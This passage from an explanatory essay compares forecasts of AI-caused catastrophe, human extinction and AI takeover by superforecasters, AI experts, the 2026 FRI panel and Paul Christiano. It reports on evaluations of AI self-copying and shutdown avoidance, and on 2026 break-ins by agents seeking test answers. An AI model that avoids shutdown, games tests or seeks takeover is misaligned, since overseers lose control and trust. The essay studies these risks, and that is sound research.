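The share in the table is a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. For catastrophes by 2100, it is about 18% (0.38 / 2.13) for the superforecasters and 25% (3 / 12) for the experts. Both groups therefore expected that a catastrophe would probably leave more than 5,000 survivors.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen by 2100 than about whether people would survive it. The experts' probability of catastrophe was 5.6 times as high as the superforecasters', but the share of that probability they assigned to extinction was only 1.4 times as high. Adopting the superforecasters' share would have lowered the experts' forecast of extinction only from 3% to 2.1%, while adopting the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe instead would have lowered it to 0.5%.

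Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast can be misleading, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.1% and 10%, respectively. The medians are 10% and 0.9%, which suggests that extinction makes up 9% of the catastrophe risk. But the three people's own forecasts give shares of 90%, 1% and 50%, with a median of 50%.

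The pattern also depends on the date. The experts' figure for catastrophe by 2050 was 6.8 times the superforecasters', and the share of that risk they assigned to extinction was 5.4 times as high, so the groups disagreed about survival almost as much as about catastrophe. For the later part of the century, they mostly agreed about survival. Between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' median rose by 1.4 percentage points for catastrophe and 0.35 for extinction, a share of 25%. The experts' rose by 7 and 1.9 points, a share of 27%. One explanation is that the superforecasters expected AI to become capable of killing everyone later than the experts did.

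The people who best predicted others' forecasts were more optimistic about survival. The share by 2100 was about 5% among the top fifth of superforecasters on reciprocal scoring and 8% among the top fifth of AI experts. But these groups had only 16 and five members, respectively, and the superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters' forecasts.

Superforecasters were still much less confident that people would survive an AI catastrophe than a nuclear one.

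| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

As a share of catastrophe risk, the superforecasters put extinction risk about ten times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons. The shares should have been similar if the forecasters had relied only on humanity's numbers and wide distribution, so they apparently thought AI could get around some of those defences.

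Other forecasts imply an even lower chance of surviving an AI catastrophe. Hadshar reports that the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 3.99% chance of an AI failure killing more than 10% of people by 2100 and a 1.9% chance of one killing more than 95%. By these estimates, nearly half of the failures that killed more than 10% would kill more than 95%. (Killing 95% would still leave about 400 million people.) An older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had a median estimate of 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it causing extinction. Taken literally, this means that an AI that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

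None of these shares is the chance of extinction after a takeover, because either a catastrophe or a takeover could happen without the other.

### A longer argument between two camps

Some readers suspected that the tournament's participants disagreed because they had not engaged properly with each other's arguments. Participants had dozens of questions to discuss, and one later recalled that some people gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. The experts and superforecasters also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

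FRI had already run a smaller project on AI alone, in April and May 2023, to find out why the two sides disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. FRI chose both groups because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent what experts in general think.

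The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A collapse that people recovered from within a few centuries would not count. Neither would an AI that ruled a billion prosperous people forever, even though they would be disempowered.

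The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. This was news about how institutions might respond, not something the sceptics had told them.

By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably did not explain much of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement:

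- how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

The third is the dispute about resilience and refuges, and the fourth includes the dispute about governments. The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long list of tasks would still require people.

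The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived.

### Evidence that might change minds

Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

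The gap would barely narrow because one discovery would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic whose estimate starts at 1% and who sees a one in five chance of a worrying result. If that result occurred, her estimate would rise to 3.37%, still far below 20%. Otherwise it would fall to 0.41%.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of harmful behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The break-ins of 2026 were such demonstrations in a sense, but the agents were looking for test answers, which provides little evidence about whether an AI could kill everyone. The development of lethal technologies was another of the sceptics' main concerns. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, so many discoveries would persuade only one side.

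The gap narrowed when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of these happening, and the concerned group gave 40%.

The concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate here was only a third higher than theirs. FRI changed both the period and the outcomes, so these medians do not show how much each change affected the gap. They also do not show that the groups agreed about extinction, because a sceptic could expect billions of people to live badly under AI and a concerned participant could expect everyone to die.

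The two groups differed more clearly on timing. Both were asked when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics did not find their low forecasts reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the chance each group had assigned to what happened.

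| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four tests mostly measure how quickly language models improved, so one misjudgment could explain all four results. If they count as a single test, the average probabilities (24.6% and 9.7%) favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

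Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters typically did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. FRI found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was, so the results do not show which long-range forecasts to trust.

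The errors about AI progress bear mainly on the chance of takeover. An AI must be very capable to seize power, so someone who underestimated AI progress probably also underestimated how soon a takeover could happen. But a gold medal in mathematics is not evidence of whether an AI could or would want to find people in the Sahara, or whether a village could live without outside supplies. If the superforecasters doubled their figure for catastrophe and left unchanged the share of catastrophes that end in extinction, their forecast of extinction would double to 0.76%, even with no new evidence about survival.

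The expected speed of AI progress is indirectly relevant to the resilience argument, because a more capable AI could also reach more survivors. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much that speed affects the forecasts. The superforecasters who answered it had earlier put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and they gave 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The experts who answered went from 2% to 6%. The later question defined extinction less precisely, but the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters' when both assumed AGI. Expecting slow progress therefore explains some of the superforecasters' optimism, but much of their disagreement with the experts must come from something else.

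Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When FRI asked the general public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one format and about 1 in 15 million in another. Professional forecasters are probably less affected by format, but the superforecasters' estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by 2030 is too small for any track record to support.

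### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe defined much as in the tournament. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two possible futures.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
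|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progress was rapid, because society would have less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which is a version of the argument from human-run governments.

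The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two leading Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as the forecast event because the models were already available.

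FRI's report on the survey gives no figure for extinction. Applying the tournament's shares of 18% and 25% to the rapid future would give a 1.8% to 2.5% chance of extinction by 2100, but this estimate is unreliable. The shares come from different forecasters in 2022, and an AI that could do physical work as well as the best people might be much better at reaching survivors than the AI those forecasters had in mind.

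### Takeover, death and a ruined future

Few published estimates give separate probabilities for AI takeover and human deaths, but Paul Christiano's do. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* quotes his figures of 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. In his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, he also put the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within those ten years at 46%.

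Christiano's 20% chance that most people die may include deaths without a takeover, such as in an AI-assisted war. Dividing it by his 22% chance of a takeover, which gives about 90%, could therefore overstate how often a takeover would kill most people. The chance of a takeover that most people survive could be anything from 2% to 22%, depending on how far the two events overlap. His third figure is the chance that humanity ruins its future. Even if that includes every future in which most people die, it leaves at least a 26% chance of a ruined future in which most people live.
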